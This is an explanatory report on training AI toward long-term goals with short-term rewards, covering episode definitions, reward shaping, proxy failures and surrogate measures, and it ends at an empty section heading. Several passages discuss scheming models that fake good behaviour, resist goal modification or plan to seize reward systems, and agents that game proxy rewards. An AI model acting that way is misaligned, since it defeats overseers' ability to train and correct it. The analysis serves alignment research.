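# Training AI for Long-Term Objectives with Short-Term Feedback

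## Why distant goals are trained with early feedback

Training an AI for a long-term objective with short-term feedback means rewarding it now for actions whose most important results come much later. The standard example is a company's profit. Suppose a developer wants a model that will help a business earn as much as possible over the next year or the next three years. Nobody can tell right away whether a price cut or a new hire helped, and even the accounts at the end of the year will show this only roughly. The developer needs a score for training long before then, so they reward something available sooner, such as the first week's sales or an experienced manager's opinion of where the decision will lead.

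The long-run objective is the late outcome the developer wants, and a proxy is whatever earns the reward early in its place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) works through the profit example in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. The developer hopes the model will learn to aim at the profit, but it might instead learn to aim at the manager's good opinion.

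### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. For the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people who work on building these tasks, and they describe the usual loop. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It attempts the task, and a grader scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful strategies more likely.

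In the rest of this report, the policy is the rule the model learns in training for choosing its next action. The reward is the score the overseer assigns. The overseer may be a person, a second model acting as judge, or people working with AI help. An episode is the stretch of activity whose results the trainers score together, though its exact boundary depends on which consequences can affect training. An update is one adjustment of the model's weights.

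Reward works by comparison. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the trainers run the same task several times and turn each reward *r* into an "advantage":

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at a task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The developer's hopes for the model affect this update only if they affect the scores.

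### Why waiting fails

The direct way to train a model for a year's profit would be to let it act for a year and then reward it based on the accounts. Carlsmith objects that "there isn't enough time". Each update produces a new policy, and that policy must be tried out before the next update. If each attempt takes a year, a thousand successive updates take a thousand years. Running copies in parallel does not shorten this. A million copies acting over the same year would make that year's update much better informed, but the next update would still need another year.

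Real training runs can use fewer than a thousand updates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually detailed report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes the training of a family of open models. The largest model went through 100 updates for tool use and 40 for web search, each based on about 2,000 attempts. The whole reinforcement-learning stage took 4.7 days. If each episode lasted a year, the 100 tool-use updates alone would take a century.

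Engineers can partly overlap producing attempts with updating the model. The K2 team let the model keep producing attempts during updates and accepted attempts begun under a slightly older policy, but dropped any that were more than five updates out of date. If each attempt lasted a year, that limit would allow about five updates a year, so 100 updates would take twenty years and 1,000 would take two hundred. Relaxing the limit would mean training on attempts from older policies, and the current policy may no longer behave the way they did.

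Trainers would also need a way to get many attempts at the same task. In the K2 tool-use training, the model made 128 attempts at each task, working on a database snapshot that trainers can restore as often as they like. Trainers cannot rerun a firm's year 128 times with the same customers and competitors.

Even with unlimited time, distant outcomes would provide little training signal. A year's profit is a single number that reflects a vast number of decisions, and it also depends on interest rates and competitors. Sparse feedback is already a problem in much shorter tasks. When a model is rewarded only for complete success, a group of eight attempts provides no training signal if all of them fail. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Tev* that this would happen in 66% of groups if the model succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time.

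### Three ways around the wait

Carlsmith describes three responses. The most direct is to lengthen the episodes as far as the schedule allows. With month-long episodes, the update can reflect an action's consequences up to a month later without anyone having to forecast them, and a model that ignored them would score worse. But a hundred successive month-long episodes take more than eight years, and a month's profit can still be a poor guide to a year's, since a firm can raise the month's profit by cancelling maintenance.

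Alternatively, the developer can keep the episodes short and reward the model according to the overseer's assessment of where its behaviour is leading. The overseer can use any results that arrive within a practical waiting time, but must judge what will happen after that. This method fits ordinary training schedules but relies entirely on the overseer's assessment. Carlsmith leaves open whether the model would learn to pursue the long-term result or a favourable assessment.

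The remaining option is not to train on the distant goal. Developers assemble an agent from trained parts, typically a language model with tools and a program that calls it repeatedly, and a user gives it the goal as an instruction. The parts learned their skills on other tasks, and no training update depended on whether the company made money. Carlsmith thinks this may be the best way to get models to pursue something like a year's profit. It relies on skills from shorter tasks carrying over to longer ones, and many seem to. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes giving Codex an empty project and asking it to build a design tool. The agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours and wrote some 30,000 lines of code. This was one experiment with an already trained model, and it was far shorter than a year-long task.

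### Task lengths and grading in 2026

A "sixteen-hour" AI task is often one that would take a human sixteen hours, as Garg (2026) points out in *Rethinking Environments for Long Horizon Work*. An agent may finish it far sooner, and only the agent's running time matters for the training schedule.

By that measure, most public training tasks are very short. Hu and colleagues timed one model on five public collections of tasks for coding and command-line agents, and the median attempt in each lasted between half a minute and two minutes. The median is 12.4 minutes in their own collection, which they built to have long tasks. They found longer tasks only in evaluation sets, which contain tens to a few hundred examples and weren't designed for training. Training tasks for office work seem similar in scale. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes tasks with spreadsheets,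 calendars and browsers in which a successful attempt takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take an agent more than 12 hours, "making end-to-end RL infeasible." So they cut attempts off at a time limit, such as two hours, and raised the limit in stages. A judge model scored whatever the agent had produced when time ran out. Although the reward came from unfinished work, this stage of training raised the model's score on PaperBench, a test of such reproductions, from 55.9 to 62.6.

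The table gives the waiting time for successive updates at several episode lengths. These times include only the episodes, not grading or computation.

| Length of one episode | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 20 hours | 8 days |
| 2 hours | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| 12 hours | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 1 month | 8 years | 83 years |
| 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |

The largest developers disclose less, and their longest training tasks may well be longer than the public ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) mentions training on real software work such as code review, and describes a model that can work over millions of tokens (word fragments) in a single task. *Kimi K3* (2026), on a very large Chinese open model, reports reinforcement learning at the scale of a million tokens, with a system for saving the state of an attempt. Neither gives a duration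 in hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives no task lengths in its account of training data and process. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in longer tasks, but even an attempt that ran for a week would be fifty times too short for the profit example.

How trainers grade an attempt depends on what they can check. For code, they run tests, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes the two usual ways to turn the results into a reward. Trainers can reward the fraction of tests passed, or give a reward only if every test passes. For the office tasks, a script inspects the files the agent leaves behind and might find that eight of ten conditions are met. The K2 team used both programmed checks and judge models. In search tasks, a judge model compared the submitted answer with a known one. In tool-use tasks, the team combined programmed checks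 on the final state of the environment with a judge model's verdicts. For longer office documents, a judge model checked the files against a list of criteria.

Such a list is called a rubric, and trainers usually use one when no program can check the work. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write in *DRACO* that programs can't check the work in most domains where agents do long tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives research and multi-step planning as examples, and notes that trainers already use rubric rewards for such agents.

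All these grades reflect how things stand when the attempt stops, or soon after. A test can show within a minute that a patch fixes a bug, but the score doesn't depend on whether the patch will make the program hard to maintain two years later. One researcher made a related complaint to Barber and Denain, saying that many solutions may pass the tests while some involve better engineering trade-offs. So ordinary agent training already rewards early evidence instead of a later result, though the gap between the two is much wider in the profit example.

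A few researchers now choose early feedback even where they could wait for the final result. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through its attempts and had a judge model use a rubric to predict which attempts were on course to pass the tests. Training on those predictions produced a model that solved 51.6% of the test problems. Training on complete attempts and real test results gave 49.7% and used about twice as many tokens. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward an overseer's forecast, especially since the predictions agreed with the real results on only 60 to 65% of the pairs compared. But the researchers had built the rubrics from earlier attempts at the same tasks, whose outcomes they knew. A developer who wants to forecast three years of profit has no comparable stock of finished attempts to learn from.

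### The same problem outside business

Late outcomes matter in ordinary conversation too. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look at people who ask chatbots for advice about relationships and hard decisions. In the usual training, raters compare two replies and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. The raters' approval is available immediately, but evidence of whether the advice was good, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, appears days or weeks later.

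Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, replying that the other person is probably just busy is reasonable and scores well. Over several weeks, these replies may keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but no single rating penalizes them for it. The researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. When a result comes late, it is hard to work out which of many earlier actions contributed to it, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

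Anderson and colleagues propose several remedies, which take increasing effort. The simplest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being. The next is to train a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part. The most demanding is to follow up with users, collect the outcomes and compare whole conversations. The developer in the company example faces much the same choices, but well-being is harder to measure in one respect, because profit eventually appears in the accounts, while a provider has to ask users how their lives went after a conversation. The researchers accept that the answers may be sparse and biased, and that collecting them raises privacy problems.

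Both settings depend heavily on the quality of the early judgement. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee facing a performance review. If the supervisor can judge well enough whether today's work will lead to long-term profit, and is hard enough to manipulate, the employee might do best by working for the profit without thinking about the supervisor. The question for AI training is whether, with good enough oversight, the policy that earns the highest reward could be one that optimises for long-term profit itself.

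## Which consequences can shape what a model learns

Suppose a model cuts a firm's prices in March, the last training update comes in July, and the firm loses customers in November. The loss of customers doesn't affect what the model learns. But if a manager worries in March that customers will leave, and gives the price cut a low reward, that worry does affect what the model learns. We need a more careful definition of an episode to tell these cases apart.

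### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith uses the term "intuitive episode" for the stretch of activity that developers choose to score together, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The "incentivised episode" is the span of time after an action over which training penalises the model for ignoring the action's consequences. A consequence counts only if it can affect the model's updates.

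Carlsmith gives the example of training that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. The incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update could depend on anything that happened after training ended. It can be much shorter. An action in mid-June has only two weeks to affect an update. If the trainers score every attempt after two hours and then reset everything, the limit may be two hours.

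The two kinds of episode often match. When trainers restore a database to the same snapshot before every attempt, nothing the model does in one attempt can help or hurt it in the next. But a developer can't assume that the two kinds match. Suppose a developer treats each token a language model predicts as a separate episode. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later predictions reuse computations from earlier tokens, so training adjusts those earlier computations partly for their usefulness later. The developer would be wrong to conclude that the model is under no pressure to prepare for later tokens.

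### Agents that can help their future selves

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a dilemma. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself (defect) or give 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperate). The developers call each day an episode. An agent that always defects earns 1 point a day, while one that always cooperates earns 10 points every day after the first. If training teaches the agent to cooperate, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

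Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test like this with different payoffs. Their agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it couldn't observe:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithms to count only the immediate reward, so they expected the agents to defect.

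With a basic policy-gradient algorithm, from the same family as GRPO, the agents learned to defect. Carlsmith was not sure this would always happen. If yesterday's agent cooperated, today's reward is much higher than expected, so training might reinforce the habit of cooperating that led to it.

With Carlsmith's payoffs, however, the average update seems to push the agent towards defecting. An agent that cooperates half the time earns an average reward of 5.5. After a gift, it earns 10 for cooperating or 11 for defecting, which is 4.5 or 5.5 above average. Without a gift, it earns 0 or 1, which is 5.5 or 4.5 below average. The agent picks today's action at random, so a gift is equally likely whichever action it picks. On average, cooperating therefore earns 0.5 less than the mean and defecting earns 0.5 more, although the gifts make individual updates noisier. In GRPO, the gifts cancel out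 completely if every attempt in a group starts from the same situation, because a gift adds 10 to both each reward and the group mean.

Q-learning gave a stranger result, with the agent alternating between runs of cooperation and runs of defection. The agent keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it chooses at random. During a run of cooperation, most cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, so the average for cooperating is fairly high. An occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting. Once defecting has the higher average, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time, until that average falls and it goes back to cooperating.

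Some agents stayed in this balance and cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, with both averages near −0.07. They cooperated because their averages counted rewards from the previous move as rewards for cooperating, not because they were planning ahead. Krueger and colleagues saw this in only 10 of 30 runs, and only after giving each agent an invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Some of these agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, whereas agents without a start like this always learned to defect.

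The researchers also tried population-based training, which adds a second layer of selection by running many learners in parallel and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, and the researchers compared learners only on their latest reward. Even so, cooperation became common when populations were large and replacement was frequent. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago too, so its latest reward tends to be higher than a habitual defector's.

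Selecting over a longer period can have the same effect. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the population method with an outer algorithm that added up rewards over several steps, the agents sometimes cooperated, but they didn't when the algorithm counted only one step.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received each gift. They also tried this in a simulated news service, where they scored a recommender on how accurately it predicted readers' clicks. A recommender can raise that score by making readers more predictable. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. Moving the recommenders around made no notable difference.

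The policy in the gradient experiments was a single number, the probability of defecting, so the results are better evidence about training algorithms than about what a large language model would plan. Still, they are a good reason to look at the whole training process before deciding what time horizon it rewards. If a company trained twenty models, let each run a business for a year and copied the most profitable one, the year's profit would affect which model survived, even if every gradient update used two-hour episodes. Carlsmith notes that researchers who try several training methods and keep the best are also loosely doing outer selection, though he thinks this selection is weak enough compared with gradient descent to ignore when estimating the risk of scheming.

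### When the overseer predicts the consequences

Forecasts make the definition harder to apply. Suppose a model acts on Monday, its action earns some gold coins on Friday, and the trainers count the coins and update the model on Saturday. Friday is inside the incentivised episode. Now suppose that on Tuesday an overseer perfectly predicts how many coins the action will earn, and the trainers use that prediction to update the model on Wednesday. The reward is the same, so the update is too. It seems odd to say that Friday's coins shaped the model in one case but not the other.

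Carlsmith accepts that one could plausibly count Friday in both cases. But it would be as if information about the coins had travelled back in time, and he prefers to avoid the philosophical trouble this brings. He therefore counts only ordinary causal influence, in which the consequence happens first and the update responds to it. He adds that an overseer who predicts well but not perfectly can still make the updates somewhat sensitive to the future.

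The causal definition is useful because overseers make mistakes. Suppose a manager predicts that a price cut will earn the firm a million dollars, but it loses money. If the reward was the manager's forecast, the model has already learned from the predicted profit, and the actual result can't correct that update. If the trainers had waited for the accounts, the reward would have reflected the lost money. The two methods produce the same updates only when the forecast is right.

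Carlsmith introduces the incentivised episode as a period beyond which "we can know by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences. A commenter beneath his essay argues that the concept is confused, because a definition can establish which events affect the updates but not which goals those updates encourage. The commenter suggests calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead.

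The commenter imagines trainers who want a model to care about what happens after some date. The trainers could reward the behaviour that best indicates such caring. With extremely good tools for reading a network's internals, they could even reward the internal patterns that make up the caring. Nothing that happens after the date would affect the updates, yet the trainers would be deliberately training the model to care about what happens then. The commenter thinks a definition is at least misleading if it implies that this training applies no direct pressure.

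They also argue that whether training favors a goal depends on how reliably the goal accompanies high scores, not on how directly training targets it. Someone who keeps a number small also keeps its square small, even if they only adjust the number. Similarly, if models that score well within the episode are more likely to care about later outcomes, training will tend to produce models that do, even if high scores don't guarantee this.

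I think the commenter is right about this — 

and Carlsmith's essay already concedes much of it. He says that if pursuing long-term profit earns the most reward, it is more natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model towards that goal. He would still call the goal "beyond-episode", because the profit itself comes too late to affect an update. Read this way, the definition survives as a statement about timing, but it gives no evidence that distant goals are unlikely. The commenter isn't sure how much this changes Carlsmith's broader conclusions. Theirs is the only comment there, and Carlsmith has not answered it beneath the essay.

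### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes later than any that could have affected training. For a model trained from January to July, maximizing profit over the next three years is mostly a beyond-episode goal, since most of that profit would come after training ends. A model can learn such a goal even if nobody intends it to. Suppose trainers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting coins within those ten minutes, or of getting as many as possible over all time. Both goals can lead to the same reward if the model never has to give up coins during the ten minutes to get more afterward.

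One reason to expect open-ended goals is that goals don't normally come with time limits. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It may learn only the goal of solving the problem, which doesn't expire after five minutes. Even if the model learns a limit, that limit may not be in calendar time. A limit of 100 clicks could cover a few minutes in training and several weeks in use, if the user is slow to reply.

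But training penalises a distant goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future mathematicians to solve the problem, it gets a low score. Trainers can also create such conflicts on purpose by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more after the episode, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this can work well on a model that doesn't yet understand it is in training. Once the model understands this, it might turn down the offer just to protect its goal from being changed.

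When a developer wants a model to pursue a distant goal, training penalizes a short-term sacrifice only if it lowers the reward. Suppose a model moves half of the marketing budget into improving the product, and the week's sales fall. Training discourages this decision if the reward is the week's sales, but the decision may earn a high score if the reward is a manager's opinion of the firm's direction.

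It isn't obvious what to call a long-term goal learned this way. Goal misgeneralisation usually means that a model learns a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the one the trainers specified. Carlsmith suggests that training for long-term profit with early rewards could be an intentional version of this. The rewards depend only on early events, so the specified goal lies within the episode, but the developer hopes the model will come to care about something later.

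But Carlsmith also sees a case for calling long-term profit the specified goal. If the overseer can tell whether the model is really optimising for long-term profit, and rewards it for doing so, then that is arguably what the overseer specified. He doesn't think the choice of term matters much, but it does affect which outcome sounds like a mistake. If the specified goal is the manager's approval, a model that cares only about approval has learned the specified goal, even though the developer was trying to avoid such a model.

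### Whether longer episodes make distant goals likelier

Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better. If pursuing a distant goal takes many such habits, long episodes may teach a model more of them. He also has an intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a whole month or year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

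There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. A month is still far shorter than a trillion years, and events that far away can't affect any training run on Earth. A model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of distant galaxies will score worse, just as it would in a five-minute episode. It also isn't clear that long time limits are harder to learn than short ones, since "a month" doesn't seem much more complicated than "five minutes".

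Carlsmith's argument about practice seems plausible, but he offers no experiment that varies episode length and then checks the model's goals. He does treat long tasks as important to the overall risk. In a comment collected in *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, he says his estimate of the probability of scheming applies specifically to goal-directed models trained on diverse, long-horizon tasks.

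Longer episodes can also make a model more dangerous without giving it a beyond-episode goal. If episodes last five minutes, a model whose only goal is high reward within the episode has little use for a three-week plan to take control of the reward system. Carlsmith points out that if episodes last a month, the same goal gives the model a reason to support such a plan.

A model trained on short episodes can still learn to plan for the distant future. If a manager scores each decision by its likely effect on profit in three years, the model has an incentive to plan three years ahead, even if it gets its reward the same afternoon. Its planning horizon then depends mainly on how far ahead the manager looks when scoring.

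## Early measurements as substitutes for the outcome

A company can measure this quarter's revenue, this week's sign-ups or the milestones a project has reached long before it knows its three-year profit. These measurements make convenient rewards because nobody has to judge where they will lead. But a developer who rewards an AI for sign-ups is assuming that the policy that gets the most sign-ups is also the best policy for profit. The AI may find a way to collect the early reward repeatedly. It may also increase sign-ups in a way that leaves profit unchanged or reduces it.

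### Bonuses for progress

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the final result. Trainers do it to speed up learning when complete successes are rare.

The extra rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a road with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move costs 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the trainers add 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point. The agent can still collect the 100 points after any number of these loops, so another loop always increases its total, and it does best by never reaching the goal.

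Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Taking the bonus back when the agent retreats fixes this. The four positions get "potentials" of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also gets 9, and the agent's bonus is the change in potential. Moving forward one position still earns 3, but moving back one now loses 3. Riding forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did without bonuses.

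Klassen's slides present a 1999 paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the bonus is

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this bonus to the original reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the trainers choose.

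To see why, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The bonuses, each discounted for its delay, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1, the term with Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the agent continues. If γ is 1, the task has to end in a state with a potential of zero. In the bicycle example, subtracting 9 from every potential achieves this without changing any bonus. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't change because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, which doesn't change which policy is best.

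The most helpful potential would be the value function, the total future reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. Nobody knows the value function before training, so Klassen suggests using an estimate of it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives such bonuses learns exactly as if the potentials had been added to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which the real rewards later correct. How much the bonuses speed up learning seems to vary. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, they helped a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster, though the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses than with ordinary shaping.

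The guarantee only holds if the agent also receives the original reward, which in the company example is the three-year profit and comes too late. Suppose the trainers stop each episode after a month and give only the bonuses. The total is then γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the best policy is whichever one leaves the firm with the highest potential at the end of the month. That means maximising subscribers if the potential is the number of subscribers, or future profit if the potential estimates it accurately. Rewarding changes in potential still stops the agent from collecting the same progress twice, but whether the policy is good for long-term profit depends on how well the potential was chosen, since no later reward corrects it.

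### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Means and ends are easy to separate in chess. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that a programmer can give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only because it helps to win, so the queen needs no separate reward. People designing rewards for a business may be tempted to reward the equivalent of the queen, hoping that a small reward would do little harm.

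Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small reward can be enough to cause the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a "common" state, where it gets no reward. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or go on to the final goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

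Take M = 100 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the intermediate goal and one at the final goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps. Now suppose the trainers use a proxy that is correct everywhere except at the intermediate goal, where it pays M/20, or 5 points, instead of −1. The average rewards per step are:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
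|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the intermediate goal | −1 | 5 |

The proxy still gives twenty times as much reward for the final goal as for the intermediate one. But the agent can collect the 5 points at every step, whereas it must wait a long time again for another 100. With a bonus of M/20, staying at the intermediate goal yields more reward whenever the average wait is longer than 19 steps, however large M is.

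Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for the same three states. They consider proxies that mix the true reward *r* with the value function V*, up to a change of scale:

proxy = (1 − β)*r* + βV*

The share β measures how much the proxy rewards a promising position as a good result in itself. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the policy with the highest average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible in this environment.

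The researchers expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They haven't proved this beyond their example, and they think real proxies will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. Still, agents have got stuck this way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. One agent, trained with a reward function learned from human feedback, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned function rewarded it for being on the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

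Marklund and colleagues explain how this can happen even though nobody decides to reward the ladder. A person comparing two clips of play tends to prefer the one that ends closer to success. The usual training method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within each clip, so it learns to assign a reward to reaching the promising position. In the simplest case, with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

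They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and builds up to longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each short success might keep producing short successes, because a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop. A software firm could have the same problem with free trials, which cost it money and are worthwhile only if some users later pay. An agent rewarded for the number of trials started may do best by recruiting people who will never buy anything.

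Rewarding changes in value avoids the loop, because an agent that stays put makes no progress. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by W. Bradley Knox and others, who studied rewarding each action by its "optimal advantage", which is the action's value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent gains nothing by waiting, and the optimal policies stay the same. However, when Knox and colleagues used a learned reward that only approximated the optimal advantage, agents that maximised it did poorly.

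### When a measurement can stand in for the outcome

Even if an agent can't go round in loops, it may raise an early measurement without improving the outcome. Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate, and they have long worried about this in medical trials. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as

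W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y is the long-term outcome, S is the early measurements, and X is what was true before the treatment. The formula means that once you know S and X, also knowing who got the treatment doesn't help you predict Y.

Correlation with the later outcome isn't nearly enough to make an early measurement a valid surrogate. Suppose two similar firms report the same sales this quarter, but one needed price cuts to reach that figure. Some of its customers may have bought early and won't be back next quarter, so its prospects are worse. In that case, this quarter's sales aren't a valid surrogate for judging price cuts, even if firms with higher sales usually make more profit later.

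Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. People who click on informative adverts are often interested in the product, so clicks will predict purchases in past data. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. An advertiser that judges it by clicks will overrate it, though probably by less if it also measures how long people spend on the website. The researchers think using several tests can likewise reduce the problem of "teaching to the test" in schools.

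Their own method combines several early measurements into one number, the surrogate index. It needs an experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements, and a separate set of older records that contain both the early measurements and the long-term outcome. The older records show what outcome people with given early measurements went on to have, on average:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

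The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group's average with the control group's. Much like a good potential in reward shaping, the index turns an early situation into an estimate of what will follow. The comparison is right only if treatment is as good as randomly assigned, the early measurements meet Prentice's criterion, and the older records are comparable, meaning that the same early measurements lead to the same average outcome for the people in the records and the people in the experiment.

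Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside county, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this effect from the early quarters alone, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties. The table compares their estimates with those from a "naive" method that assumes the early effect on employment will last.

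| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true value of 6.4, while the naive estimate was almost twice as high. The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, and its effect on employment was large at first and then faded. Someone using early employment to choose between this programme and one that taught skills more slowly could easily have picked the wrong one.

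The index also depends on which measurements go into it. With three or fewer quarters of data, knowing who had been in the programme still helped to predict long-term employment, so the measurements failed Prentice's criterion. With six quarters, knowing this barely helped, but the comparability assumption still failed. People in Riverside had detectably different outcomes from people elsewhere with the same early measurements, though the gap was only about one percentage point.

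But Athey and colleagues could run these checks only because they had the nine-year results. When the outcome is missing from the experiment and the treatment is missing from the older records, no test can show whether the assumptions hold. Without Prentice's criterion, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. They therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. A firm could do the same for decisions it has made many times.

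Training an AI is a harder test of the index than evaluating one job programme. GAIN's designers were trying to get people into work, and didn't choose the programme from thousands of options because it scored well on the index. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, favours whatever raises the score. If an index built from ordinary adverts overrates clickbait, training will push the model towards clickbait, and clicks will no longer predict purchases as they did before.

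### A heart drug that improved the wrong thing

In a well-known medical case, an early marker improved while the outcome got worse. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) explains that these are a risk factor for sudden death, but that doctors didn't know whether treating them with drugs reduced the risk. To find out, the researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

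Researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, puts survival after a year at 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, reports that the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, the danger the extra beats were supposed to predict, was 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo.

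A system that rewarded doctors for suppressing extra beats would have rewarded them for prescribing these drugs. The extra beats were a good way to tell which untreated patients were in danger, but a bad way to choose a treatment, because the drugs affected survival in a way that the beat count didn't capture. A different treatment might have suppressed the beats safely. A developer therefore can't establish once and for all that a measurement is a good proxy, since it may be reliable for one kind of action and disastrous for another.

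### Managers and quarterly earnings

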